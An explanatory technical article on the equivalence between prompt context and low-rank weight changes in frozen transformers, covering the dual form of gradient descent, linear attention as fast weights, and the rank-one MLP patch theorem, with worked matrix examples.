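# When a prompt acts like a weight update: the equivalence between context and low-rank weight changes in frozen networks

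## Frozen weights, prompts and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine that computation. Once a developer puts a model into service, the weights are normally frozen, meaning that they stay fixed while the model is in use. Every user gets the same weights, and no conversation changes them.

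A frozen model can go from failing a task to doing it well when its prompt includes a few examples. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 494 million weights, on six simple tasks: antonyms, capitals of countries, past tenses, French translations, doubling a number and adding seven to it. They kept the weights fixed throughout. The model got 0.3% of the answers right on average with only the test item in the prompt, and 89.3% with 16 solved examples before the item. Going from 8 to 16 examples raised the score by 4.1 points, and going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 0.4.

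The 0.3% somewhat understates the model's ability, because the bare prompt does not name the task and the model mostly copied the item back. The examples may have done little more than indicate which of its existing skills to use. Arithmetic with altered rules is harder to explain that way. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) took calculations from school maths problems and changed the rules, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication or every result might have a constant added. Memorised arithmetic then mostly gives wrong answers. Without examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 19.8%, about the share of problems where the ordinary answer happens to be correct. Eight examples raised its score to 73.3%, and 64 raised it to 83.3%. A plain statement of the rule without examples did about as well (83.7%). Small models gained much less from the same prompts. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5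 with half a billion weights scored no higher than 8% at any of the four prompt lengths in the main comparison, even with 512 examples.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They contrasted it with fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing training on data for one task, typically thousands of examples. GPT-3 instead got as many examples as would fit in its input, usually 10 to 100, and its weights did not change. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Here, too, in-context learning means better performance on a task because of examples or instructions in the context, with no change to the weights, whichever of the two is happening.

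Context means everything in the model's input besides the token it is currently processing. (These models handle text in tokens, each of which is a word or a fragment of a word.) The context includes instructions, examples, documents that a user pastes in, and the model's own earlier output. For example, GPT-5 ran in its reasoning mode in the altered-arithmetic test, so by the time it answered, its context included text it had generated itself.

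Two mathematical results show that training on examples and putting examples in a prompt are more alike than they look. Stating these results requires some linear algebra and a rough outline of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

### Linear layers and a single training step

Inside the network each token is a vector, a list of numbers; in Qwen2.5-0.5B the list has 896 entries. The commonest operation on such a vector is the linear layer, which multiplies it by a weight matrix:

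$$y = Wx$$

Some linear layers also add a fixed vector $b$, the bias. Entry $W_{ij}$ of the matrix sets how strongly input number $j$ feeds into output number $i$.

Some matrices have a very simple structure. The outer product of two vectors $u$ and $v$, written $uv^{\mathsf T}$, is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Multiplying it by a vector $x$ gives

$$(uv^{\mathsf T})x = u\,(v^{\mathsf T}x),$$

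where $v^{\mathsf T}x$ is the dot product of $v$ and $x$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. So the output always lies along $u$, and the input only decides how much of $u$ comes out. An input at right angles to $v$, with a dot product of zero, produces nothing. A matrix of this kind (leaving aside the all-zero one) has rank one. A sum of a few of them is a low-rank matrix.

A low-rank matrix has few independent directions, but it can still have a large effect. Skianis and Likas also fine-tuned their Qwen model while allowing only a rank-one change to one matrix. About 5,800 trainable numbers determined the change to some 4.36 million entries, and the resulting model averaged 88.2% on the six tasks with no examples in the prompt.

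Rank-one matrices turn up in training without anyone asking for them. Gradient descent, the basic training method, measures the network's error on an example with a single number, the loss $L$, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. For a linear layer, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $y$: a vector that records how the loss would respond to a nudge in each output number. Since $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, the chain rule gives

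$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\,x_j .$$

That is the outer product of $g$ and $x$. With a step size $\eta$ (the learning rate), the update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\,x^{\mathsf T} = e\,x^{\mathsf T}, \qquad e = -\eta\, g .$$

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) calls $e$ the error signal. One training step on one example changes the weights by the error signal times the input, which is a rank-one matrix. Training usually processes examples in batches, so each step adds a sum of such matrices.

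A case small enough to check by hand: let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=Wx=\begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose that the right output was $(2, 3)$. Take half the squared distance to the target as the loss. Then $g$ is simply output minus target, $(-1, 1)$, and a learning rate of 0.1 makes the error signal $e = (0.1, -0.1)$. The update and the new matrix are

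$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2\\-0.1&-0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.2\\-0.1&1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same input now gives $(1.5, 3.5)$, halfway to the target. The step changes the layer's output only for inputs that are not at right angles to the training input. For example, $(2, -1)$ is at right angles to it and gives $(2, -2)$ both before and after the step.

### Attention

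A linear layer handles each token separately. Attention is the operation that carries information from one token to another, and it is how the context gets in at all. In the notation of Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, slightly simplified, the current token has the vector $x$ and the context tokens have the vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Three trained matrices turn these into a query, keys and values:

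$$q = W_q x, \qquad k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i .$$

The dot product of the query with a key scores how relevant that context token is to the current one. In the simplest version of attention the scores directly multiply the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i (k_i^{\mathsf T} q)\, v_i .$$

Standard transformers put the scores through a function called softmax first, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one:

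$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(k_i^{\mathsf T} q/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j^{\mathsf T} q/\sqrt d)} .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They divided the scores by $\sqrt d$ because they suspected that large scores would make the softmax gradients too small to train on.

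Softmax makes each context token's influence depend on all the others, and much of the exact theory covers only attention without it. Suppose that two context tokens have scores of 2 and −1 (after the division). Without softmax, those scores are the multipliers, while softmax turns them into 0.95 and 0.05. If a third token that also scores 2 is added, the first two contributions stay the same without softmax, and the new one is added to the sum. With softmax, the multipliers become 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, so the first token's share almost halves although neither it nor the query changed.

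The network computes the multipliers $\alpha_i$, known in the literature as "attention weights", afresh for every token of every prompt. They are therefore not frozen weights, unlike $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which come from training.

In a language model, the sum includes the current token and the tokens before it, and a mask blocks later tokens. Attention therefore still produces an output when the whole context is removed, because the token attends only to itself. Real models also run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combine the results. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

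### The transformer block

A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same layout and different weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 of them and the largest GPT-3 had 96. Each block applies attention and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that begins with a linear layer. Leaving out normalisation, and writing $C$ for the context, the block computes

$$a = x + \text{Attn}(C, x),$$
$$\text{output} = a + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 a + b_1) + b_2 .$$

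The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately; in the original design it replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The additions of $x$ and $a$ are residual connections, which let each part of the block add a correction to its input vector instead of having to rebuild it.

Vaswani and colleagues applied the same MLP to each position separately, and later designs mostly do the same. The MLP therefore has no direct access to the context. An instruction or example can affect it only through the vector $a$, which the MLP first multiplies by $W_1$. A change in the context thus reaches the MLP as a change in the input to one linear layer.

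Present-day models differ in the details. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) describes the block of Google's Gemma models, which has no bias vectors and rescales $a$ to a standard size before the MLP. In place of the single matrix $W_1$, it has two. It passes the output of one through the function $\sigma$, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the output of the other. Attention still comes first, followed by linear layers that receive the context only through their input.

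### Equal outputs, different steps

Two methods are functionally equivalent if they give the same output, whether or not they go through the same steps. For example, you can sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the product. Both methods give 5,050, so you can't tell from the answer which one someone used, but only the first goes through the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on.

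Irie and colleagues define two systems as equivalent if their outputs agree for every input, regardless of how much computation each needs. This is a far stronger condition than similar test scores. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, rank-one fine-tuning came within about a percentage point of the prompted model's accuracy, but fine-tuned models gave the same answer as the prompted model on only 81 to 83% of test items. When the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, the rank-one version's accuracy fell to 48%, while prompting with examples held at 89%.

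The two results are exact equalities under stated conditions. A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as its dual form, which is the initial weights plus softmax-free attention over the training inputs, with the error signals as values. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for any single token, the effect of a piece of context on a transformer block equals the effect of a rank-one change to the first weight matrix of the MLP, plus a bias correction if the block has residual connections.

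Neither equality is evidence about the steps a model takes internally. Dherin and colleagues say explicitly that the computation with altered weights is "never performed on the hardware". The model runs attention over the prompt as usual, and its weight file does not change. They prove that a shorter prompt with edited weights would have given the same result. The algebra alone cannot settle whether anything the model does internally deserves to be called learning.

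The results matter for safety because some arguments for trusting a deployed model assume that it no longer changes. A developer tests a model, freezes its weights, releases it, and expects the test results to describe what users will get. The weights do stay fixed, but if text in a prompt can shift an output exactly as a weight edit would, fixed weights alone do not keep behaviour close to what the tests recorded. A frozen model is still one fixed function from input text to probabilities, so a tester and a user who supply the same prompt under the same conditions get the same probabilities, up to rounding, but testers cannot try every prompt.

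## A trained linear layer as attention over its training examples

The weight matrix of a trained linear layer is a running total. Each step of plain gradient descent on an example adds one outer product of error signal and input, so after $T$ steps from initial weights $W_0$ the layer has the matrix

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,x_t^{\mathsf T}.$$

Multiplying a new input $x$ by this matrix gives

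$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t^{\mathsf T}x)\,e_t .$$

The sum on the right is attention without softmax, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys, and the error signals as the values. The full expression is the dual form, which can be computed from only $W_0$ and all the training inputs and error signals. Irie and colleagues call the ordinary product $Wx$ the primal form.

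Irie and colleagues say that none of the mathematics is new. They credit it to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer, who in 1964 pointed out the two forms for the perceptron, an early neural network. Textbooks usually give the result for a layer with a single output. Irie and colleagues applied it to full weight matrices inside deep networks, described it in terms of attention, and ran it on real training data.

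The equality holds for any differentiable loss and any surrounding network, because these affect only the values of the vectors $x_t$ and $e_t$. Each example in a batch contributes its own pair, and an example used ten times during training contributes ten pairs.

### Two training steps by hand

As an example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs starts from $W_0 = 0$ and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5 and a loss of half the squared distance to the target. With this loss and learning rate, the error signal is $0.5\,(\text{target} - \text{output})$.

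The first example is $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with target $(2, 0)$. The layer outputs $(0, 0)$, so $e_1 = (1, 0)$. The second is $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with target $(0, 2)$. The layer has already taken one step and now outputs $(1, 0)$, so $e_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. The two updates add up to

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the test input $x = (2, 1)$, the primal form gives $Wx = (0.5, 3)$. The dual form never builds $W$. It takes the dot products $x_1^{\mathsf T}x = 2$ and $x_2^{\mathsf T}x = 3$ and uses them to weight the error signals:

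$$2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(-0.5, 1) = (0.5, 3).$$

$e_2$ depends on the weights after step one. If the layer had processed both examples in one batch, it would have computed $e_2 = (0, 1)$ from the initial weights, and the test output would have been $(2, 3)$. Training on the same examples in the opposite order gives $(2, 2)$. Once the pairs are on the list, their order doesn't matter, because their contributions are summed and the error signals already reflect the order of training.

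In the later layers of a deep network, the keys also depend on the stage of training. These layers take their inputs from earlier ones, whose weights change during training too, so the same picture produces a different key each time it comes up. The network computes the query with its final weights.

### Consequences and limits

Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in the dual form, because every pair stays in the sum. The layer can still get worse on its old examples, though. After step one above, its output for $x_1$ was $(1, 0)$, halfway to the target of $(2, 0)$. After step two the output is $(0.5, 1)$, which is further off, because $x_2$ overlaps with $x_1$ and so the second error signal now contributes too.

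Training does not change the layer's output, $W_0x$, for an input $x$ at right angles to every training input. For example, if one pixel is black (zero) in all the training pictures, gradient descent never changes the weights attached to that pixel. If a test picture is bright only at that pixel, its output comes from the initial weights alone. In the worked example, only the zero input is at right angles to both training inputs, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ span the two-dimensional input space.

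The decomposition into pairs is also not unique. The final matrix above can also be built from the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with its own two columns, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, as values. The test output is again $2\,(0.5, 1) + 1\,(-0.5, 1) = (0.5, 3)$. Any matrix with $n$ columns can be written with $n$ such pairs, however many examples it was trained on. So you can't use the dual form to recover the training data from the finished weights alone. Irie and colleagues had to record the inputs during training, and they say their analysis does not apply to models that have already been trained.

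The equality holds for one layer at a time. The network applies the function $\sigma$ between layers, so a deep network is a chain of these lookups rather than a single lookup. Pedro Domingos argued in 2020 that a whole network trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, a predictor that compares its input with stored examples. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the dual form, which is exact for each layer.

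The dual form also needs far more storage than the trained matrix, because it keeps both $W_0$, which is already as big as that matrix, and a list that grows with every training example. For a single attention layer of the largest GPT-3, Irie and colleagues estimated 14 petabytes, based on 300 billion training tokens with about 12,000 numbers each. The extra storage adds no ability, since the dual form computes the same function as the fixed-size matrix. Irie and colleagues suggested that a sharper way of retrieving examples, such as softmax, might make better use of the storage.

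Schlegel and colleagues tried replacing linear attention with softmax attention and found that the substitution doesn't work directly. A gradient step should be able to change the layer by an arbitrarily small amount. But with softmax, a new key takes attention weight from all the others however small its value is, so the output jumps. The error signals from the linear case are no longer the right values to store. To address this, the researchers attached an adjustable weight to each stored entry and derived a new learning rule. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their networks beat ordinary ones trained with plain gradient descent and roughly matched the best ordinary ones. However, they are different from ordinary networks, and no fixed-size matrix reproduces them.

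### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

Few large models are trained with plain gradient descent, so it matters what the usual refinements do to the formula. Momentum adds to each step a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step. Each outer product then enters the total several times, with shrinking strength, and collecting the terms gives

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-\beta^{\,T-t+1}}{1-\beta}\; e_t\,x_t^{\mathsf T}.$$

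Momentum keeps the same pairs but changes the multiplier on each. With $\beta = 0.9$, the latest training example counts once and a very old one almost ten times. In the worked example, the first pair counts 1.9 times and the test output becomes $(2.3, 3)$. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes momentum as a second level of memory, in which one matrix accumulates gradients and is then used to update the weights.

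Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a small fraction $\delta$ at every step, which gives

$$W = (1-\delta)^T\,W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\delta)^{T-t}\, e_t\,x_t^{\mathsf T}.$$

With this change, the influence of older examples fades. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, an example from 10,000 steps ago keeps 37% of its original strength, and one from 100,000 steps ago keeps less than 0.01%. The initial weights fade in the same way. The sum is still softmax-free attention over the training inputs, with rescaled values. Schlegel and colleagues also extend their framework to momentum and weight decay.

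Adam, the optimiser behind most transformers in one variant or another, does more damage. It divides each entry of the update by a running estimate of how large that entry's gradients have been. Leaving out its momentum part, write $s_{ij}$ for the resulting scale factor. An example then contributes to output number $i$ the amount

$$e_{t,i}\,\sum_j s_{ij}\,x_{t,j}\,x_j .$$

In the plain formula, the dot product of the training input and the new input is one number that multiplies the whole error signal. Adam scales each entry of the update separately, so each output number has its own weighted version of that dot product, and there is no single attention weight per example. The scaled update also generally doesn't have rank one. The outer product of $(1, 1)$ with itself, for example, has four entries equal to one, and halving one of them produces a matrix of rank two. The scale factors also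 depend on the gradients of earlier examples, so it is unclear which example a given change belongs to.

A matrix trained with Adam can still be decomposed into keys and values, as every matrix can, but the training inputs and their error signals no longer provide that decomposition. Schlegel and colleagues say they do not yet know how to derive their method for Adam or for Muon, a newer optimiser. The dual form is therefore exact for plain gradient descent, with or without momentum and weight decay, but at best a rough guide to the weights of a model trained with Adam.

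### Experiments with recorded training data

Irie and colleagues tested whether the attention weights in the dual form show which training examples matter for a prediction. They trained small networks with plain gradient descent and recorded every input to every linear layer as a key. They then fed in a test example, used each layer's input as the query, and computed its dot product with all of that layer's keys.

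The main network had three linear layers, with 800 units in each of its two hidden layers. Training ran for 3,000 steps on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 128 images per step, so each layer had 384,000 stored slots. The network classified 97% of the test digits correctly. It had about 1.3 million weights, while the stored keys contained roughly 920 million numbers.

The best-matching training images were often of the wrong digit. For one test image of a 6, some training images of a 0 scored as high as the 6s or higher, although the network classified the image correctly. Totals were more informative. The researchers added up the attention weights for each digit and checked how often the digit with the largest total was the network's answer, averaging over five training runs:

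| Linear layer | Network right: largest total matches its answer | Network wrong: largest total matches its answer | Network wrong: largest total matches the true digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

With ten digits, chance would be around 10%. The totals therefore track the network's output, including when it is wrong, and they track it better in later layers. But they are far from fully accounting for it, even though the dual form is exact, because the analysis uses only the keys. An example that the network already classified confidently when it came up in training has an error signal near zero, so it contributes almost nothing however well its key matches the query. Irie and colleagues also tried weighting by the length of the error signals but found no consistent trend, presumably because length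 ignores the sign of each entry.

They then trained a network on MNIST for 3,000 steps, followed by another 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. It reached 85% accuracy on the clothes, but its accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%. The dual form makes this catastrophic forgetting unusually easy to see. The sum still contains all the digit pairs, and leaving out the clothing pairs in every layer would restore the network that scored 97%. But the clothing pairs are in the sum too, and digits match many of their keys. In one case, the network read a clear 1 as a 3, and the largest total in its last layer went to class 3 of the clothing set, which is dresses.

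At least under plain gradient descent, fine-tuning a model to stop doing something also adds terms to the sum and removes none. The finished weights alone may not be enough to recover the old behaviour, though, because separating the old terms from the new ones requires the training record or a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning.

The language experiments were much less ambitious because Irie and colleagues lacked the resources to do the same analysis on a large transformer. They used a single-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. One model learned from about two million words of Wikipedia and another from a book of Aesop's fables. For a test sentence about a warship beginning "Her principal role", the three best-matching training passages all came from articles about warships and had similar wording ("Her main battery guns", for example). A similarly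 built sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among the top matches. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers don't report how often such matches make sense, and the results don't show what the same analysis would find in a current model.

### Prompts that write a matrix

The algebra does not require that the keys and values come from training. In softmax-free attention over a prompt, the context tokens supply them, and the same regrouping gives

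$$\sum_i (k_i^{\mathsf T}q)\,v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i\,k_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)\,q = W_C\,q .$$

So attention over the context $C$ equals a linear layer whose matrix $W_C$ is computed from the prompt. Suppose two context tokens have keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and values $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, and the current token's query is $(2, 1)$. The output is $(0.5, 3)$, and $W_C$ is the same matrix that two training steps produced in the worked example. The two tokens produce it without any change to the trained matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$.

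Each new token adds an outer product to $W_C$, but the matrix stays the same size. A model of this kind can therefore discard the tokens it has read and keep only the matrix. Its work per token stays constant as the text grows, whereas standard attention has to go through all the earlier tokens each time.

Researchers call such a matrix fast weights, because it changes with every input while the trained, slow weights stay fixed. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the idea to the 1980s, when several researchers proposed networks whose weights change at two speeds. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber added the idea of programming, in which one network learns to generate the weight changes of another. Generating a whole matrix of changes is impractical for all but tiny networks. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*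 (2021) recounts that he proposed in 1991 to generate two vectors instead and use their outer product, a rank-one update.

In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced the linear transformer, which replaces softmax with a function that allows the regrouping above. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this model is formally equivalent to the fast-weight networks of the 1990s.

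A fixed-size matrix has limited capacity. If keys have $d$ entries, at most $d$ of them can be at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, the stored values start to mix on retrieval, as they did in the two-example case. Irie and Gershman report that the linear transformer performs much worse than the standard one in practice. They attribute the difference to softmax, which can sharply select one stored item from many. Without softmax, attention over a growing list of keys and values can compute only what a fixed-size matrix can.

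The two uses of the identity also differ in their values. An error signal depends on what the layer currently outputs, which is why $e_2$ was $(-0.5, 1)$ and not $(0, 1)$. In plain softmax-free attention, the value $v_i = W_v c_i$ does not depend on what $W_C$ already contains, so the prompt adds to the matrix without correcting errors in it. With suitable trained weights, the values can act as error signals for simple tasks, and designers can also build the correction into the layer, as Schlag and colleagues did. Conversely, *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) rewrites a gradient step taken during inference as attention without softmax.

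### Extending it to softmax

Most deployed language models use softmax attention at least in part, and softmax attention has no equivalent matrix $W_C$. Doubling the input to a matrix always doubles its output. In the two-token example, with the scaling by $\sqrt d$ left out, doubling the query from $(2, 1)$ to $(4, 2)$ changes the softmax attention output from $(-0.10, 0.73)$ to $(-0.32, 0.88)$, which is not double.

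*Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a translation system that looks up similar passages in a store of translated text and mixes the words it finds into its predictions. Without the softmax, the lookup amounts to a change in the output layer's weights. Its values are the retrieved words themselves, whereas fine-tuning that layer would use the retrieved words minus the probabilities the model already gives them. In tests on five German–English datasets, the system's predictions were closer to those of a model with a fine-tuned output layer than to those of the original model or of one fine-tuned throughout. These results support treating the lookup as an approximation of fine-tuning the output layer, but not as an exact equivalent.

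Ren and Liu (2024), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, kept the softmax and changed the space in which the layer is linear. They used a feature map, a function $\phi$ that turns each vector into a longer one such that

$$\exp(k^{\mathsf T}q) = \phi(k)^{\mathsf T}\phi(q).$$

When $k$ and $q$ are single numbers, the power series of the exponential provides one:

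$$\phi(k) = \Big(1,\; k,\; \tfrac{k^2}{\sqrt2},\; \tfrac{k^3}{\sqrt6},\; \dots\Big).$$

The list never ends, so an exact feature map for the exponential has infinitely many entries. With it, softmax attention becomes

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{D}\Big(\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\mathsf T}\Big)\phi(q), \qquad D = \sum_j \phi(k_j)^{\mathsf T}\phi(q).$$

Apart from the factor $1/D$, this is again a linear layer, applied to $\phi(q)$ instead of $q$. Ren and Liu split the sum in the brackets in two, treating the part from the query's own text as the initial weights of a separate model, $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, and the part from the examples in the prompt as the change to those weights from one step of gradient descent. They prove that this model's prediction after the step equals the attention layer's output.

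The equality is correct, but it holds for one query at a time. Ren and Liu call $D$ a constant, although it contains the query, so each new query needs its own initial weights and its own gradient step. $D$ also contains the examples, so the starting point of the "training" already depends on the training data. If the examples take up 90% of the softmax shares, the supposed initial weights are a tenth of what they would be without examples. A description that holds for all queries has to keep the division. The prompt fixes one matrix for the numerator and one vector for the denominator, and the output is the numerator divided by the denominator.

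The loss in this account is the negative dot product between each value and the model's output for the matching key, divided by $\eta D$. It has no minimum, because larger weights can always lower it, and its gradient does not depend on the model's current predictions. Any sum of outer products is one gradient step on a loss of this type, so the match with gradient descent follows from the form of attention alone, whatever the task in the prompt.

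Ren and Liu checked the theorem on a small attention layer trained for linear regression, with 15 examples in the prompt. Representing the exponential exactly takes infinitely many features, so they approximated it with 1,200 random ones. After 15 steps, the separate model's prediction matched the attention output. The attention layer also used the random features in place of true softmax, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well the random features approximate softmax. Irie and Gershman note that such approximations do poorly in practice.

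The theorem also leaves out residual connections and normalisation. Ren and Liu do extend it through the MLP by treating the function $\sigma$ as a fixed pattern of units switched on or off. That pattern, like $D$, depends on the prompt and the query.

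## A prompt's effect as a rank-one change to the next layer's weights

Softmax attention over a prompt is not equal to any single matrix, so Dherin and colleagues place the equivalent weight change one step later, in the first linear layer of the MLP. The context affects that layer only by shifting its input vector, and a change in a linear layer's weights can always reproduce the effect of a shift in its input.

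For the current token, let $a$ be the MLP's input vector without a given piece of context, and $a+\delta$ its input vector with that piece. The difference $\delta$ is the context vector. The piece can be the whole prompt or part of it, such as an instruction before a user's question. If we remove only the instruction, the question stays in the context and affects both $a$ and $\delta$.

For a single softmax attention head, the context vector has a simple form. Let $r$ be the attention output without the piece, $s$ the total share of attention that the piece gets, and $\bar v$ the average of its values, weighted by attention. Adding the piece scales all the other shares down by the factor $1-s$, so the output moves from $r$ to $s\bar v + (1-s)r$, and

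$$\delta = s\,(\bar v - r).$$

The piece moves the attention output a fraction $s$ of the way towards its own values. If the piece gets almost no attention, $\delta$ is close to zero. With several heads, each head contributes such a shift, and the block combines them.

For example, let the current token be $x = (1, 0)$ with value $(0, 1)$. With no context, the token attends only to itself, so $r = (0, 1)$ and $a = x + r = (1, 1)$. Add one context token with value $(4, 1)$ that gets half the attention. Then $\delta = 0.5\,\big((4, 1) - (0, 1)\big) = (2, 0)$, and the MLP receives $(3, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

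### The formula and its proof

Write $W$ for the first weight matrix of the MLP. With the context in place, the layer computes $W(a+\delta)$. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result from $a$ alone:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = W(a+\delta).$$

Subtracting $Wa$ from both sides leaves the condition $\Delta W\,a = W\delta$. Dherin and colleagues' solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\|a\|^2},$$

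where $\|a\|^2 = a^{\mathsf T}a$ is the squared length of $a$. This is the outer product of $W\delta$ and $a$, divided by a number, so it has rank one. To check it, multiply by $a$:

$$\Delta W\,a = W\delta\,\frac{a^{\mathsf T}a}{\|a\|^2} = W\delta .$$

The rest of the MLP receives only this layer's output, so it also computes the same thing as before. The formula needs $a$ to be nonzero, because every matrix maps the zero vector to zero, so changing the weights would not affect the result.

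Take the matrix $W$ from the first worked example, with the $a$ and $\delta$ above:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $W\delta = (2, 0)$ and $\|a\|^2 = 2$, so the patch and the patched matrix are

$$\Delta W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

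With the context, the original matrix turns $(3, 1)$ into $(3, 2)$. The patched matrix produces the same output from $(1, 1)$, the input without the context.

The patched matrix can also be written as a product:

$$W+\Delta W = W\Big(I+\frac{\delta\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\|a\|^2}\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The matrix in brackets does not involve $W$ at all. It turns $a$ into $a+\delta$, and $W$ then acts as usual. So the patch restores the missing shift just before the original layer, and the formula merely counts this step as part of the weights.

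The proof uses only two vectors, one computed with the context and one without, and doesn't depend on how attention works. Dherin and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore also holds for recurrent networks and any other layer that can take in a context. Because the theorem is so general, the equality provides no information about what the context does. Adding random noise to the MLP's input would also be equivalent to a rank-one weight change.

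### Why this is the smallest change

Other weight changes work just as well for the current token. In the example, the condition is that the change turns $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 0)$, and every matrix of the form

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}p&2-p\\t&-t\end{pmatrix}$$

does that. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The patch has $p=1$ and $t=0$, and its norm is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Putting the whole change in one entry ($p=2$, $t=0$) gives a norm of 2, and $p=1$, $t=5$ gives about 7.2.

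The patch is always the smallest. Suppose $M$ is another matrix with $Ma = W\delta$, and let $D = M - \Delta W$. Then $Da = 0$, so every row of $D$ is at right angles to $a$. Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $a$. Matching rows of the two matrices are therefore at right angles to each other, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|M\|_F^2 = \|\Delta W\|_F^2 + \|D\|_F^2 .$$

So $M$ is larger than the patch unless $D$ is zero. Dherin and colleagues also prove this with Lagrange multipliers, in a result they added in a later version of their paper. The norm of the patch is $\|W\delta\|/\|a\|$, which is large when the layer strongly amplifies the context vector or when $a$ is short.

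The patch has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $a$. If $a^{\mathsf T}u = 0$, then $\Delta W u = 0$ and $(W+\Delta W)u = Wu$. In the example, $u = (1, -1)$ gives $(1, -2)$ with either matrix. A gradient step has the same property with respect to its training input. In a model with 896 numbers per vector, the patch has no effect along 895 independent directions, but actual token vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular, so it does change the layer's output for most other tokens.

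Even among rank-one changes there is a choice. Dherin and colleagues show that the ones that work are exactly those of the form

$$\frac{(W\delta)\,w^{\mathsf T}}{w^{\mathsf T}a},$$

where $w$ is any vector that is not at right angles to $a$. With $w=(1, 0)$, the example gives the matrix that has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It produces the same output for the current token, but it spares the inputs at right angles to $(1, 0)$ instead of those at right angles to $(1, 1)$. The model's output for the token cannot settle which of these changes the prompt "really" made. Choosing the smallest is a convention, though a reasonable one.

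### Long prompts and prompts in pieces

The patch has rank one because it has to be right for only one vector, and a single outer product is enough for that. For the current token, a one-word prompt and a 300-page book both produce a rank-one change, so the rank doesn't indicate how much information the prompt contains or how much it changes the output.

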